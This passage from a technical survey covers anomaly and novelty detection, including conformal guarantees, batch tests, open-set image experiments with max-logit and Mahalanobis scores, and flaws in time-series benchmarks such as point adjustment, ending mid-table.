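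Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2022), in *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories*, found a similar sensitivity on six standard datasets, where overestimating α by at most one percentage point raised the false-alarm rate by up to 25 points. They also explain that the data cannot determine α in general, because any larger value fits the mixture equally well if some nominal inputs are counted as unknowns. Several estimators of α worked well with enough data, but none has a guaranteed upper bound, so the guarantee on misses still depends on expert knowledge.

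The guarantee still holds if the fraction of unknowns changes after training, but not if their distribution changes. It therefore covers only new examples of the kinds of unknown that were already in the mixture. If OneWheels go on sale after the team has collected the mixture, the guarantee does not cover them.

### Conformal p-values and false alarms

A guarantee on false alarms needs much less. The team sets aside n nominal inputs that played no part in training the detector, and computes their anomaly scores. For a new input x with score A(x), the conformal p-value is

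$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration scores at least as high as } A(x)}{n+1}$$

If 3 of 99 calibration scores are at least as high as the new input's score, p is (3 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.04. When the new input is nominal, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores (ties only raise p). Raising an alarm when p ≤ 0.05 therefore flags at most 5% of nominal inputs, however poor the detector is.

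The formula does not limit how many anomalies the detector misses. If the anomaly score were a random number, the p-values would still be valid, but the detector would catch only 5% of anomalies. A score that ranks anomalies as more normal than nominal data, as flow likelihood did with house numbers, would catch even fewer.

With n calibration scores, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). A team that wants at most one false alarm per million nominal frames therefore needs at least 999,999 calibration scores.

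The 5% is also an average over possible calibration sets. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates how all later p-values are smaller if the calibration scores happen to be low. With 99 calibration scores, a particular detector's actual false-alarm rate has a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points around 5%. With 9,999 scores, this falls to 0.2 points.

The p-values are not independent because they all share one calibration set, and this matters when a team checks many inputs together. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) proves that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alarms that are false. To keep this rate to 10% among 1,000 inputs, the procedure finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most k × 0.1/1,000, and flags the k inputs with the smallest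 p-values. To be flagged, a lone anomaly would need a p-value of at most 0.0001, which requires at least 9,999 calibration scores. If there are 20 clear anomalies, 499 scores can be enough.

*Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) derives upper bounds on the share of alarms that are false. The bounds hold at all thresholds simultaneously, so an analyst can choose the threshold after seeing the results. The anomalies may come from any mix of distributions, but the nominal inputs must still match the calibration data.

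The p-value is valid if the calibration inputs and the new input are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Sensor streams often break this requirement. Suppose a team calibrates on 12,000 frames from ten drives, and the score hardly changes within a drive. A new drive has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring higher than the other ten, yet every frame in such a drive gets a p-value of 1/12,001. Using one score per drive makes the p-values valid again, but raises the smallest possible value to 1/11.

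Drift can push the false-alarm rate up or down. If nominal scores follow a standard normal distribution and snow raises them all by one standard deviation, the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 26%. A fogged lens that lowers the scores by the same amount would reduce the rate to 0.4%, but the detector would probably miss more anomalies too.

One fix is to recalibrate regularly on recent data, but a slowly growing fault would then enter the calibration set and start to look normal. Another is to give more weight to calibration frames that resemble current conditions. This requires estimating how conditions have changed, and it cannot help with snow if the calibration set contains no snowy frames.

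### Tests on a batch

A batch of frames can reveal a shift that no single frame shows, such as a rise in how often cyclists appear. If cyclists appear in 2% of frames in one city and 4% in the next, 1,000 independent frames would include about 20 with cyclists in the first city, with a standard deviation of 4.4, and about 40 in the second. A count of 40 is therefore strong evidence of a shift from the first city.

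Two-sample tests do this without anyone having to decide to count cyclists. They compare a batch of new data with a nominal reference sample:

- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two samples. It works on one measurement at a time, such as an anomaly score.
- Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) works in many dimensions. It takes the average similarity within each sample, adds the two, and subtracts twice the average similarity between the samples. The result is close to zero if both come from the same distribution.
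- Classifier tests train a network to tell the batch from the reference. If it can do so on data held back from training, the distributions differ.

Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies*, note that classifier tests lose power when anomalies are rare. Their own method, SPARKER, looks for small regions where the batch contains more or fewer points than the reference predicts. It models the logarithm of the density ratio as a function f made of a few bell-shaped bumps, or kernels, with adjustable centres and heights, and minimises

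$$L = \sum_{x \in \text{reference}} w\,\big(e^{f(x)} - 1\big) - \sum_{x \in \text{batch}} f(x)$$

where w scales the reference to the size of the batch. The test statistic is t = −2L.

Suppose a region contains 1% of the reference and 2% of a batch of 1,000 points. The best f is ln 2, or 0.69, inside the region and about 0 outside it. The first sum is 10 × (2 − 1) = 10 and the second is 20 × 0.69 = 13.9, so t is about 7.7. For a region chosen in advance, chance would produce a t this large in roughly one batch in 200. But SPARKER searches for the region, and a search will find some odd cluster in almost any batch, so the method repeats the whole search on many anomaly-free batches. Its p-value is the share of those batches with a result at least as extreme.

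The kernels start wide to explore the data, then gradually narrow. They also compete for points. In a one-dimensional trial with anomalies at −5 and −10, two competing kernels settled on one anomaly each, but without competition both settled on −10. Grosso and colleagues applied the method to gravitational-wave signals, particle jets, butterfly photographs and lines from Dante's *Divine Comedy*, among other data. They report that a few kernels can locate statistically significant anomalies in representations with thousands of dimensions.

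None of these datasets is a driving log, and the method assumes independent observations. A camera running at 12 frames a second takes 83 seconds to record a batch of a thousand frames, during which a car at 54 kilometres an hour travels 1.25 kilometres. If only one frame every five seconds differs enough to count as independent, collecting the batch takes 83 minutes. Both are too long for a car to wait before deciding whether to brake for an unfamiliar object.

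The result also applies to the batch as a whole. The kernels can identify a region with more points than expected, but most of the points there may be normal. In the example above, about 10 of the 20 would have been there anyway. The test also can't distinguish nightfall from a new kind of vehicle, since either could produce a significant result. An operator could still run such a test overnight on recordings from the whole fleet and have people inspect the frames near each kernel before the cars return to a new district.

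## Image experiments: what learned features fail to show

Because pixel distances are a poor guide to novelty, many detectors measure distance or confidence in a representation that a network has learned. To test this approach directly, researchers take a collection of labelled photographs with many classes, train a classifier on some of the classes, and treat the rest as novel.

### Distance scores at the level of chance

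*Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection* (Garrepalli, 2022) ran this test on CIFAR-100 with 80 known and 20 novel classes, and repeated it with five different splits of the classes. ResNet-34, a common 34-layer image network, learned to classify the known classes. The representation z was the list of values in the last layer before the class scores. Each test set held equal numbers of known and novel images.

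An isolation forest on this representation had an AUROC of 0.51, and the local outlier factor had 0.44. Scores based on the classifier's indecision did better. The highest class probability, known as max softmax, reached 0.68. The best was max logit, at 0.72. A logit is a class's raw score, which the network computes as a weighted sum of the features:

$$\ell_k = \sum_j w_{jk}\,z_j, \qquad A(x) = -\max_k \ell_k$$

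Max softmax loses the overall level of the logits in the conversion to probabilities, and max logit keeps it.

An AUROC of 0.72 is still modest. If the scores of known and novel images followed two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that accepted 95% of the known images would miss about four fifths of the novel ones.

Dietterich suggests why distance performs so poorly. A plot of the features of a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes shows that training has moved images from those classes away from the centre into separate clusters. Some images from the other four classes overlap these clusters, but most stay near the centre. Novel images are therefore mostly inliers, so a rule that looks for outlying points in sparse regions will tend to miss them.

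Distance-based anomaly detection works better when the network is trained for it. Garrepalli also trained a CIFAR-10 network to place images of the same class close together and images of different classes far apart. The performance of the local outlier factor rose from 0.44 to 0.66, still below the 0.78 of max logit on the ordinary classifier.

### Two oracles

AUROC may be low because the representation has lost the information that marks an image as novel, or because the score fails to use information that is still there. Garrepalli separates these two causes by deliberately including novel images in the training data, which a fair test of anomaly detection would exclude.

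An oracle detector keeps the representation z but replaces the anomaly score with a classifier. Garrepalli labels images as known or novel and trains a random forest of 1,000 decision trees to distinguish them using only z. If the forest succeeds, z must contain the information needed to do so.

An oracle representation comes from a network trained on all the classes, including the novel ones. An oracle detector built on it gives an estimate of how well the same architecture could perform if its designers had known the novel classes in advance.

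The best results came from a hybrid network that learned both to classify its input and to rebuild it, as Pomerleau's network had learned both to steer and to rebuild:

| AUROC of the hybrid network | Max logit | Oracle detector | Oracle detector on oracle representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6 known and 4 novel classes | 0.787 | 0.983 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-100, 80 known and 20 novel classes | 0.724 | 0.828 | 0.857 |

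In both rows, replacing the score gains much more than replacing the representation. Garrepalli concludes that researchers should work mainly on better scores. The lower ceiling on CIFAR-100 suggests that representations also need work when there are many known classes, possibly because a novel object shares features with more of them.

However, the oracle detector learned from other images of the novel classes in the test, so it could use features that a detector trained on nominal data has no way to identify as relevant. Part of the gap between 0.724 and 0.828 may therefore be impossible to close with any score that a team could use in practice.

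Another oracle might extract more, so the oracle's result is also not a true upper bound. On the hybrid CIFAR-10 representation, a forest that only had to separate known from novel reached 0.983, while one that also had to identify the known class reached 0.851. The classifiers were also weak on CIFAR-100, with 56 to 58% accuracy, compared with about 75% for the best published networks at the time.

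### The familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer propose that max logit identifies novel classes mainly by detecting the absence of familiar features, which they call the familiarity hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, if elephants are novel, the score drops because the elephant's head doesn't activate the features the network has learned, not because the network reacts to the trunk and tusks.

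Their first evidence is that, in the network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, an image of a known class raised about ten features above 1 on average, while an image of a novel class raised about six. But the difference might have come from the background, so they needed to know which features respond to the object itself.

Dietterich and Guyer used PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs in which people have traced the outline of each object. They blurred the object strongly, left the rest of the picture sharp, and compared the features before and after. A feature that changes must depend at least partly on the object. It is called a presence feature if blurring weakens it and an absence feature if blurring strengthens it. Each feature also counts for or against a given class, depending on the sign of its weight, which makes four groups.

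They then took photographs from classes the network had not learned and calculated how much each group of features lowered the logit compared with a typical known image. For the photograph with the lowest max logit, presence features that count in favour of the class accounted for 6.2 points of the drop, and absence features that count against the class accounted for 1.1. The other two groups together accounted for less than 0.2. Across all 857 novel images, the presence features in favour of the class produced nearly all the variation in the score.

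Features that respond to the object and count against the known classes contributed almost nothing to the drop. They would have accounted for most of it if the network had detected something foreign in the picture. However, blurring leaves the object's outline in place, so the method may miss features that respond to its shape.

The hypothesis predicts two kinds of error. Suppose the class "elephant" has a weight of 1 on each of three features (large ears, wrinkled grey skin and thick legs), and the detector raises an alarm when the max logit is below 5.

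| | Ears | Skin | Legs | Logit | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary elephant | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 | No |
| Elephant with wings | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 | No |
| Elephant mostly hidden by a lorry | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | Yes |
| Unfamiliar machine | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Yes |

The winged elephant is Dietterich's own example. Wings are not among the features used to recognize elephants, so the animal passes as an ordinary elephant. The hidden elephant has no new features, but so many familiar ones are missing that it scores the same as the machine.

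Dietterich and Guyer used blur as an extreme form of obstruction to test the error with hidden objects. Max logit separated sharp known objects from sharp novel ones with an AUROC of 0.67, which fell to 0.54 when they blurred the known objects. The winged elephant remains a thought experiment, but its result follows directly from how a logit is computed. For the same reason, a photograph containing both a familiar object and a novel one will tend to pass the anomaly check, because the familiar object keeps the max logit high.

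They also predicted that max logit would beat the Mahalanobis distance, a common distance score for networks. If μ_k is the average representation of class k and Σ describes how the features spread and vary together within classes, the score is

$$A(x) = \min_k\,(z-\mu_k)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu_k)$$

The Mahalanobis distance divides each deviation by the feature's spread before squaring it, so a deviation of 3 counts as 9 on a feature with a standard deviation of 1, but only as 0.09 on a feature with a standard deviation of 10. All classes share one Σ, so a feature has the same weight for every class, even those for which it is irrelevant. Max logit uses separate feature weights for each class. It scored 0.88 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.60 for the Mahalanobis distance, and 0.76 compared with 0.54 on CIFAR-100 with ten known and ten novel classes.

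Dietterich concludes that real novelty detection requires distances or a model of which features occur together, since only these could detect that wings on an elephant are anomalous. But the distance scores performed worst in these experiments.

### Better classifiers as better detectors

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) argue in *Open-Set Recognition* that much of the apparent progress in open-set methods came from better classifiers, and that a carefully trained ordinary classifier does as well as the specialised methods.

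Across the standard small benchmarks and three methods, accuracy on the known classes and AUROC for detecting novel ones had a correlation of 0.95. Some of this must reflect the datasets, because handwritten digits are easy on both measures and small varied photographs are hard on both. The ImageNet tests avoid that problem because they compared networks of many designs that had all learned the same 1,000 classes. The correlation in these tests was 0.88 when the novel classes were close in meaning to the known ones and 0.63 when they were distant. Within the ResNet family, it was at least 0.99 in both cases.

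Vaze and colleagues then improved the classifier by training it for longer, varying the training images more, and using label smoothing, which sets the training target slightly below full confidence in the right answer. On TinyImageNet, with 20 known and 180 novel classes, the AUROC of max softmax rose from 0.577 to 0.827. Switching to max logit raised it to 0.830. Across six benchmarks, better training and max logit together raised AUROC by an average of 15.6 percentage points, 13.9 of which came from better training. The resulting method did slightly better on average than the best specialised methods.

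Their explanation relies on calibration, the match between a classifier's confidence and how often it is right. A classifier that makes fewer errors is usually better calibrated, so its low confidence should be a more reliable sign that something is wrong. But calibration concerns inputs like the training data, so a network trained only on vehicles may still be confident when shown a dog.

The paper also introduced a harder set of tests, the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which covers bird species, car models, aircraft types and ImageNet categories. For birds, the researchers compared species by labelled attributes such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. A max-logit detector found dissimilar new species with an AUROC of 0.88 and similar ones with 0.79. On ImageNet the figures were 0.79 and 0.73.

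These tests also show that Scheirer and colleagues' measure of openness predicts difficulty poorly. Increasing the number of novel ImageNet classes from 1,000 to 10,000 raised openness from 18% to 59% but lowered the AUROC by only about 0.6 points. Choosing novel classes closer to the known ones lowered the AUROC by 5 to 6 points. The underlying problem is that a classifier tends to mistake a very similar novel class for a known one, with high confidence. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap".

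The two accounts are partly compatible, because a better classifier probably has more specific features, and a novel object will activate fewer of them by accident. They differ on what problem remains once the classifier is very good. A perfect classifier of known animals would still classify the winged elephant as an elephant, since accuracy on known classes does not require it to take wings into account. Vaze and colleagues do not claim to have solved the problem, and they warn against relying exclusively on such detectors in practice.

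### A classifier of airplanes, cats and trucks meets dogs

Li and colleagues, who argue that OOD detection methods answer the wrong questions, showed that an accurate classifier can still fail to distinguish a new class from the ones it was trained on. They trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95% accuracy. When they gave it images of dogs, the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 0.537.

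The network only had to distinguish cats from airplanes and trucks. Almost anything furry with four legs would be a cat in that task, so the network did not have to learn how cats differ from dogs. More pictures of the three classes might have raised its accuracy to 100% without teaching it that difference. More strangely, a small network trained on only cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks with high confidence.

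Li and colleagues split the error of the Mahalanobis distance into parts to find out how common the problem is in larger networks. They used two ResNets and two vision transformers, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches, all trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The novel images came from three collections: ImageNet-OOD, with classes from the larger ImageNet collection that the networks had not learned to name; iNaturalist, with plants and animals; and Textures, with close-up patterns.

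For each pair, they trained an oracle detector, a linear classifier, on the features of known and novel images. The error from indistinguishable features is 1 minus the oracle's AUROC. To measure the error from irrelevant features, they found the directions in which the known and novel features together vary most, kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, and chose the number that gave the best AUROC. The error is the improvement in AUROC over using all the features.

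Suppose the plain Mahalanobis distance scores 0.75, the version with selected features 0.87 and the oracle 0.92. Of the 0.25 error in the plain version, indistinguishable features then account for 0.08, irrelevant features for 0.12 and other causes for 0.05. In the real tests, selecting features raised the score by more than 10 points on average. For the vision transformers, it raised the score almost to the oracle's.

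However, selecting the directions requires the novel images, and a selection made for one kind of novel image doesn't carry over to another. The 32 directions that worked best for detecting ImageNet-OOD images with one transformer made it much worse at detecting textures and iNaturalist species. This bears on Garrepalli's advice to work on scores, because the representation may contain the necessary information, but which part of it matters depends on the kind of novel image the system encounters.

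Li and colleagues call the error from indistinguishable features irreducible. That claim is too strong when the oracle is linear, because a more flexible oracle might separate features that a flat boundary cannot. The results also don't rule out useful feature selection without anomalies. Max logit selects features by their importance to each known class, and this raised the AUROC well above chance on CIFAR-100.

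### Uncertain labels and unfamiliar inputs

Scores based on logits can also flag a familiar image as anomalous because its label is uncertain. A photograph of a desk, for example, may contain a keyboard, a mouse and a screen, all of them ImageNet classes, so several labels are correct and the classifier does not clearly favor one. When Li and colleagues used such scores to separate images like this from ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

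The opposite error also occurs. ImageNet networks were about as confident on the striped patterns in the Textures collection as on their own test images, and every logit-based score the researchers tried did roughly as well as chance. They then measured FPR95 for 14 networks, including large pretrained ones, on all three collections. The average was above 60% for each logit-based score, so on average these detectors accept most novel images as familiar.

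With a ResNet-50, max logit missed fewer textures than max softmax (54% against 66%) but more of the images in ImageNet-OOD (80% against 77%). The advantage that Garrepalli, and Vaze and colleagues, found for max logit evidently depends on the network and on the novel images.

A designer could fairly defend logit scores as warnings of likely error, since doubt about the label is worth an alarm whatever its cause. A car that can't tell whether a shape is a cyclist or a signpost should slow down even if its training data included thousands of both. But the scores don't help when the network classifies a dog as a truck with high confidence, and these confident mistakes are the ones a novelty detector has to catch.

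### Teaching the network about outliers

An obvious repair is to include some outliers in training. Outlier exposure keeps the usual loss on labelled images and adds a second term for a collection of unrelated ones:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\big[\mathrm{CE}(f(x),\,y)\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[\mathrm{CE}(f(x'),\,u)\big]$$

Here CE is the cross-entropy, the usual measure of the mismatch between predicted and desired probabilities, and u gives every known class the same probability. The network learns to classify the known images and to assign equal probability to all classes for the outliers.

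Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without the outlier exposure term. The term improved detection of new categories on most of their test datasets but not on handwritten digits, probably because digits look so unlike the photographs used as outliers.

The improvement came with a loss of accuracy on the ordinary test images, and a loss of more than 10 points on images with a covariate shift. These included the same ten kinds of object photographed for other collections, and CIFAR-10 images with artificial snow, frost, fog, blur or noise. The network had learned to make low-confidence predictions on a wide range of pictures, including some unfamiliar pictures of familiar things.

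For a driving system, this would mean a better chance of noticing a OneWheel and a worse chance of recognising a parked car in snow. The experiment covers one small network and one set of outliers, so the size of the loss may differ elsewhere. But the conflict is general, because designers usually want the classifier to ignore changes in appearance, and a detector that relies on that classifier's confidence can't easily detect a change the classifier has learned to ignore. Outlier exposure also tends to lose its advantage over other detection methods when the tests move from small images to large collections, where scores that keep the overall strength of the features hold up better.

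Adding a class called "anything else" has a similar limit. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to the extra class because they resemble cups, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. To choose good examples, a team needs some idea of what will appear.

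Another approach is to measure uncertainty about a network's weights, for instance by how much several networks disagree. This uncertainty shrinks as the training data grow. In a test with airplanes, dogs and trucks, Li and colleagues found that adding more pictures of these three classes made detection of other classes worse, until it was close to that of a single network. The added pictures settled how to tell the three classes apart but gave little evidence about whether a fourth exists.

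The sum of the Mahalanobis distance and max softmax did better on textures for some networks but had no consistent advantage on the other two collections. When the features of a novel image match those of a known class, the logits also match, because the network computes them from those features.

### Larger networks and broader training

Perhaps these failures only reflect small networks with narrow training. Dietterich expects broader training to supply many of the missing features.

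An experiment with Guyer supports part of this. It used ten known and ten novel classes from CIFAR-100 and compared a network trained on the known classes alone with one trained on the known classes plus the remaining 80. The anomaly score used only the logits of the ten known classes. Training on the extra classes raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.89, although neither network had seen the novel classes. The extra classes probably included some that were similar to many of the novel ones, because CIFAR-100 arranges its classes in related groups of five. The Mahalanobis distance still reached an AUROC of only 0.59 on the improved features.

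Li and colleagues tested the effect of scale more directly by comparing twelve networks, from a ResNet-18 to the largest DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on a huge collection of internet images. Size and broader training helped. On ImageNet-OOD, max logit at the 95% threshold missed 80% of novel images with a ResNet-50 and 45% with the largest DINOv2.

That network's oracle detector, which had trained on labelled novel images, still had an error of over 5% on ImageNet-OOD. An AUROC of 0.95 means that the detector ranks one in 20 pairs of a known and a novel image in the wrong order. If the scores for known and novel images followed bell curves of equal width, it would also mean missing a quarter of the novel images at the threshold that accepts 95% of known ones. Detectors that hadn't trained on labelled novel images did worse, and using the novel images to choose the right features would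 have closed much of the gap. The error from indistinguishable features fell very slowly with size.

In a wider survey of 54 networks, the AUROC of max softmax rose almost linearly with ImageNet accuracy up to about 75%. Above that, networks with similar accuracy differed considerably in detection on ImageNet-OOD, depending on their earlier training data. The best had trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that supplied the novel classes. Vaze and colleagues also found a vision transformer that beat their trend, and pointed out that its training data included some of the supposedly unseen categories.

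Whether it is fair to include the novel classes in pretraining depends on the purpose. A company that wants its cars to recognise kangaroos as unknown should include kangaroos in the pretraining data, and the same method is a good way to cover other things that people already know about but have left off the label list. The result is weak evidence about an object that doesn't exist yet, because no pretraining collection contains it. Dietterich and Guyer's experiment is closer to that case, since neither of their networks had trained on the novel classes.

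These figures are for DINOv2, a model from 2023, and later vision and vision-language models may perform differently. The oracle's error falls slowly, which is a reason to test those models rather than assume that size has solved the problem. The test would need classes that are absent from the model's training data, and these become harder to find as that data covers more of the internet.

### From photographs to a stream of frames

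All of these experiments test the detector on separate photographs, usually with one main object in each. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) notes that the test set typically holds equal numbers of familiar and novel images. That balance doesn't affect AUROC or FPR95, but it does affect what fraction of alarms are correct.

On 1,000 known and 1,000 novel images, a detector with an FPR95 of 66%, close to the averages above, raises 340 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so 87% of its alarms are correct. If only one image in 10,000 is novel, a million images contain 100 novel ones. The detector catches 34 of them and raises about 50,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a thousand is correct.

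Seeing an object in many frames might help the detector. If a OneWheel stays in view for three seconds, a camera running at 12 frames a second records it 36 times. If errors were independent from frame to frame, a detector that misses 66% of novel images would miss all 36 frames in fewer than one in a million encounters. But if the network classifies the board as a scooter in one frame, it will probably do so in the next, and it may miss the board for the whole encounter. Tests on separate photographs cannot measure how strongly errors in neighbouring frames depend on one another.

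Image experiments also can't show when an alarm would come. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a van is partly hidden at first, so a score based on familiarity may flag an ordinary person, then stop as more of the body appears. A novel vehicle in the distance may cover too few pixels to activate any feature strongly, and the score may not settle until the car is close. A test on photographs marks each of these frames right or wrong, but doesn't measure whether the alarm would leave the car enough time to respond before it reaches the object.

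## Benchmarks on sensor streams

Sensor streams are ordered in time, unlike collections of separate photographs, so a benchmark built on them can in principle measure when a detector raises an alarm and how many false alarms it raises. A typical benchmark consists of many recordings. Each has a stretch of normal data for training and a later stretch in which people have marked the anomalous points, and the detector scores every point.

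*No Scale Left Behind* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the multivariate datasets that earlier research settled on. SMAP and MSL contain telemetry from a NASA soil-moisture satellite and the Mars Science Laboratory. SWaT and WADI come from small water plants that researchers built to study attacks on industrial control systems. SMD and PSM record the workload of computer servers. SMD has 28 recordings with 38 channels each, so these benchmarks test how methods handle patterns in time more than how they handle inputs with thousands of dimensions.

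### Four flaws in the older datasets

In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh (2020) examined SMD, the NASA data and two popular collections of mostly single-channel recordings from the companies Yahoo and Numenta, but not the water-plant data. They concluded that most of the recordings had at least one of four flaws, and that much of the field's apparent progress might be an illusion.

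Many of the problems are trivial, which Wu and Keogh define as solvable with one line of basic code. For example, if a channel reads 20, 21, 20, 22, 21, 60, 21, the rule "flag any change larger than 10" finds the anomaly. Rules of this kind solved 316 of the 367 Yahoo series, and 193 of them needed only one adjustable number. A brute-force search chose the numbers separately for each series, so the rules could not be deployed as detectors. Still, because such simple rules can solve these series, success on them is poor evidence for a complicated network. In about half of the NASA recordings, the anomalous values differ from the normal ones by orders of magnitude, and Wu and Keogh considered only about a tenth of the recordings even mildly challenging.

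In some recordings, far too much of the data is anomalous. In three of the NASA recordings, a single continuous anomaly takes up more than half of the test data. Having several anomalies in one recording also makes detectors hard to compare. Wu and Keogh imagine a pump that weakens over ten days and spoils a batch every midnight. Two detectors might each find one of the ten anomalies, but one that catches the first can save ten batches, while one that catches the last can save only one.

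Labels are often wrong. In one recording from the Mars mission, a signal freezes three times in much the same way, but only one freeze is labelled. A detector that finds all three is therefore scored with two false alarms. Numenta's record of taxi demand in New York has five labelled events, but Wu and Keogh found at least seven others that stand out just as clearly, including Independence Day and a protest march. They also attribute the anomaly labelled as the New York marathon to the clocks changing on the same day.

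The last flaw is in recordings of machines that run until they fail. These recordings stop soon after the anomaly, so a rule that always flags the final point is very likely to be right.

Wu and Keogh released a replacement, the UCR archive, in which each series contains exactly one anomaly and the detector only has to locate it. They confirmed some of the anomalies with a second instrument. For example, where one pulse recording looked slightly odd, an electrocardiogram showed an abnormal heartbeat. Other anomalies are artificial but plausible. In a recording of the right footsteps of a person with a limp, they replaced a single step with one from the left foot.

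This design makes scoring simple, but because one anomaly is guaranteed, it doesn't test whether a detector raises alarms when there is none. Wu and Keogh acknowledge that false alarms need a separate test. *PaAno* (Park and Kang, 2026) later listed the restriction to a single anomaly among the unrealistic assumptions of common benchmarks.

### Point adjustment

Bad data were only part of the problem, because a common way of scoring gave high marks to detectors that did little. Most papers report the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged points that are anomalous (precision) with the share of anomalous points that the detector flags (recall):

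$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here TP counts the anomalous points the detector flags, FP the normal points it flags, and FN the anomalous points it misses. Point adjustment changes these counts before the F1 calculation. If the detector flags at least one point in an anomalous segment, every point in that segment counts as a true positive.

In a recording of 10,000 points with one 500-point anomaly, a detector that flags 1% of points at random will flag, on average, 5 anomalous points and 95 normal ones. The chance that it flags at least one point in the anomaly is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%.

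| Scoring | TP | FP | FN | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each point separately | 5 | 95 | 495 | 0.02 |
| Point adjustment, once any point in the segment is hit | 500 | 95 | 0 | 0.91 |
| The segment counts as one event | 1 | 95 | 0 | 0.02 |

The inflation depends on anomaly length. If the same 500 points formed 100 separate anomalies of 5 points each, random flags would hit only about 5 of them, and the adjusted F1 would be about 0.08. Random flagging therefore benefits most on datasets with long anomalies, such as some of the NASA recordings. Guo and colleagues cite a finding by Kim and others that random scores can exceed an adjusted F1 of 0.70 on most of the standard datasets.

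Point adjustment is reasonable in principle because, as Si, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *TimeSeriesBench*, a single alarm during a fault is enough to send an operator to look. But one lucky flag in a 500-point segment counts as 500 true positives, while a false alarm counts as only one false positive. Counting each segment as one event removes this imbalance but treats a brief glitch and a long breakdown as equally important. As a compromise, Si and colleagues give a segment of k points a weight of ln(k + e). For 500 points the weight is 6.2, which raises the random detector's F1 to about 0.12.

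They also propose counting an alarm only if it comes within a set number of points after the anomaly starts. With a limit of three points, random flags would succeed only about 3% of the time. This test matters more for a car that has to brake than for an operator who reviews a server log. But it requires labels that correctly mark the start of each anomaly, and Si and colleagues report that many datasets lack them.

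### Simple and deep detectors on corrected data

In 2024, Qinghua Liu and John Paparrizos published TSB-AD, a benchmark that corrects many of these faults. *PaAno+* (2026) reports that TSB-AD's univariate part has 350 test series averaging about 52,000 points each, 4.5% of them anomalous, and that its multivariate part has 180 series averaging about 109,000 points each, 5% of them anomalous. The benchmark does not use point adjustment.

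The benchmark's creators discarded series with faulty labels or too little context. According to *Patch-based Memory Gate Model in Time Series Foundation Model* (2025), they kept 228 of the 250 UCR series, 28 of the 58 from Numenta and 259 of the 367 from Yahoo. The cleaning evidently removed bad labels more thoroughly than easy problems. Wu and Keogh had solved all but 51 of the original Yahoo series with one line of code each, so at least 208 of those kept can be solved that way.

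The main measure is VUS-PR. Lowering the alarm threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision, and the area under the resulting precision-recall curve is the average precision over all levels of recall. VUS-PR averages this area over a range of buffer widths around each labelled anomaly, so an alarm that comes slightly early or late earns some credit. A perfect detector scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.05, the share of anomalous points here, or somewhat more because of the buffers.

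Under these rules, simple methods did surprisingly well. Park and Kang compared 39 existing detectors on the univariate series. Principal component analysis on short windows, a close relative of the linear autoencoder, scored highest at 0.42. A fine-tuned version of MOMENT, a pretrained network with 110 million parameters, reached 0.39. Anomaly Transformer, a network designed for this task, scored 0.12, and its AUROC was 0.50, the same as chance.

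On the multivariate series, plain principal component analysis scored 0.31 and took a tenth of a second per series. DeepAnT and OmniAnomaly, two established neural networks, also scored 0.31, and CATCH, with 211 million parameters, scored 0.30 in 40 seconds. KAN-AD, a small network that models normal patterns with smooth curves, scored 0.40. A neural network can therefore beat principal component analysis on these series, but size alone brought little improvement, and many published networks had no advantage over this decades-old method.

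### Scores in 2026

The best newer detectors clearly outperform principal component analysis. Park and Kang's own detector, PaAno, applies PatchCore's patch-and-memory approach to short, overlapping stretches of a time series. It replaces the pretrained network with a small one, trained on the normal data to place a patch close to a slightly shifted copy of itself and far from dissimilar patches. With only 0.3 million parameters, PaAno scored 0.53 on the univariate series and 0.43 on the multivariate ones.

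Guo and colleagues then reported 0.57 and 0.47 for MSCAD, which combines three autoencoders that work on patches of 4, 16 and 64 points. The different patch lengths matter because most anomalies in the benchmark last fewer than 16 points, while about one in eight lasts at least 128. Letting the autoencoders exchange information raised the univariate score from 0.54 to 0.57.

Time-series foundation models are networks pretrained on large collections of recordings from many fields. Some can assign anomaly scores to a new series without further training. The first ones did poorly on TSB-AD; TimesFM, a 200-million-parameter model that Google trained to forecast, scored 0.30. More recent ones do much better. *LLM-Generated Feature Pools for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Attia El Hili, Tiomoko and Ancourt, 2026) gives 0.59 for the best one on the public leaderboard, a version of Time-RCD.

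| VUS-PR on TSB-AD | Univariate | Multivariate |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly Transformer | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| TimesFM (pretrained) | 0.30 | |
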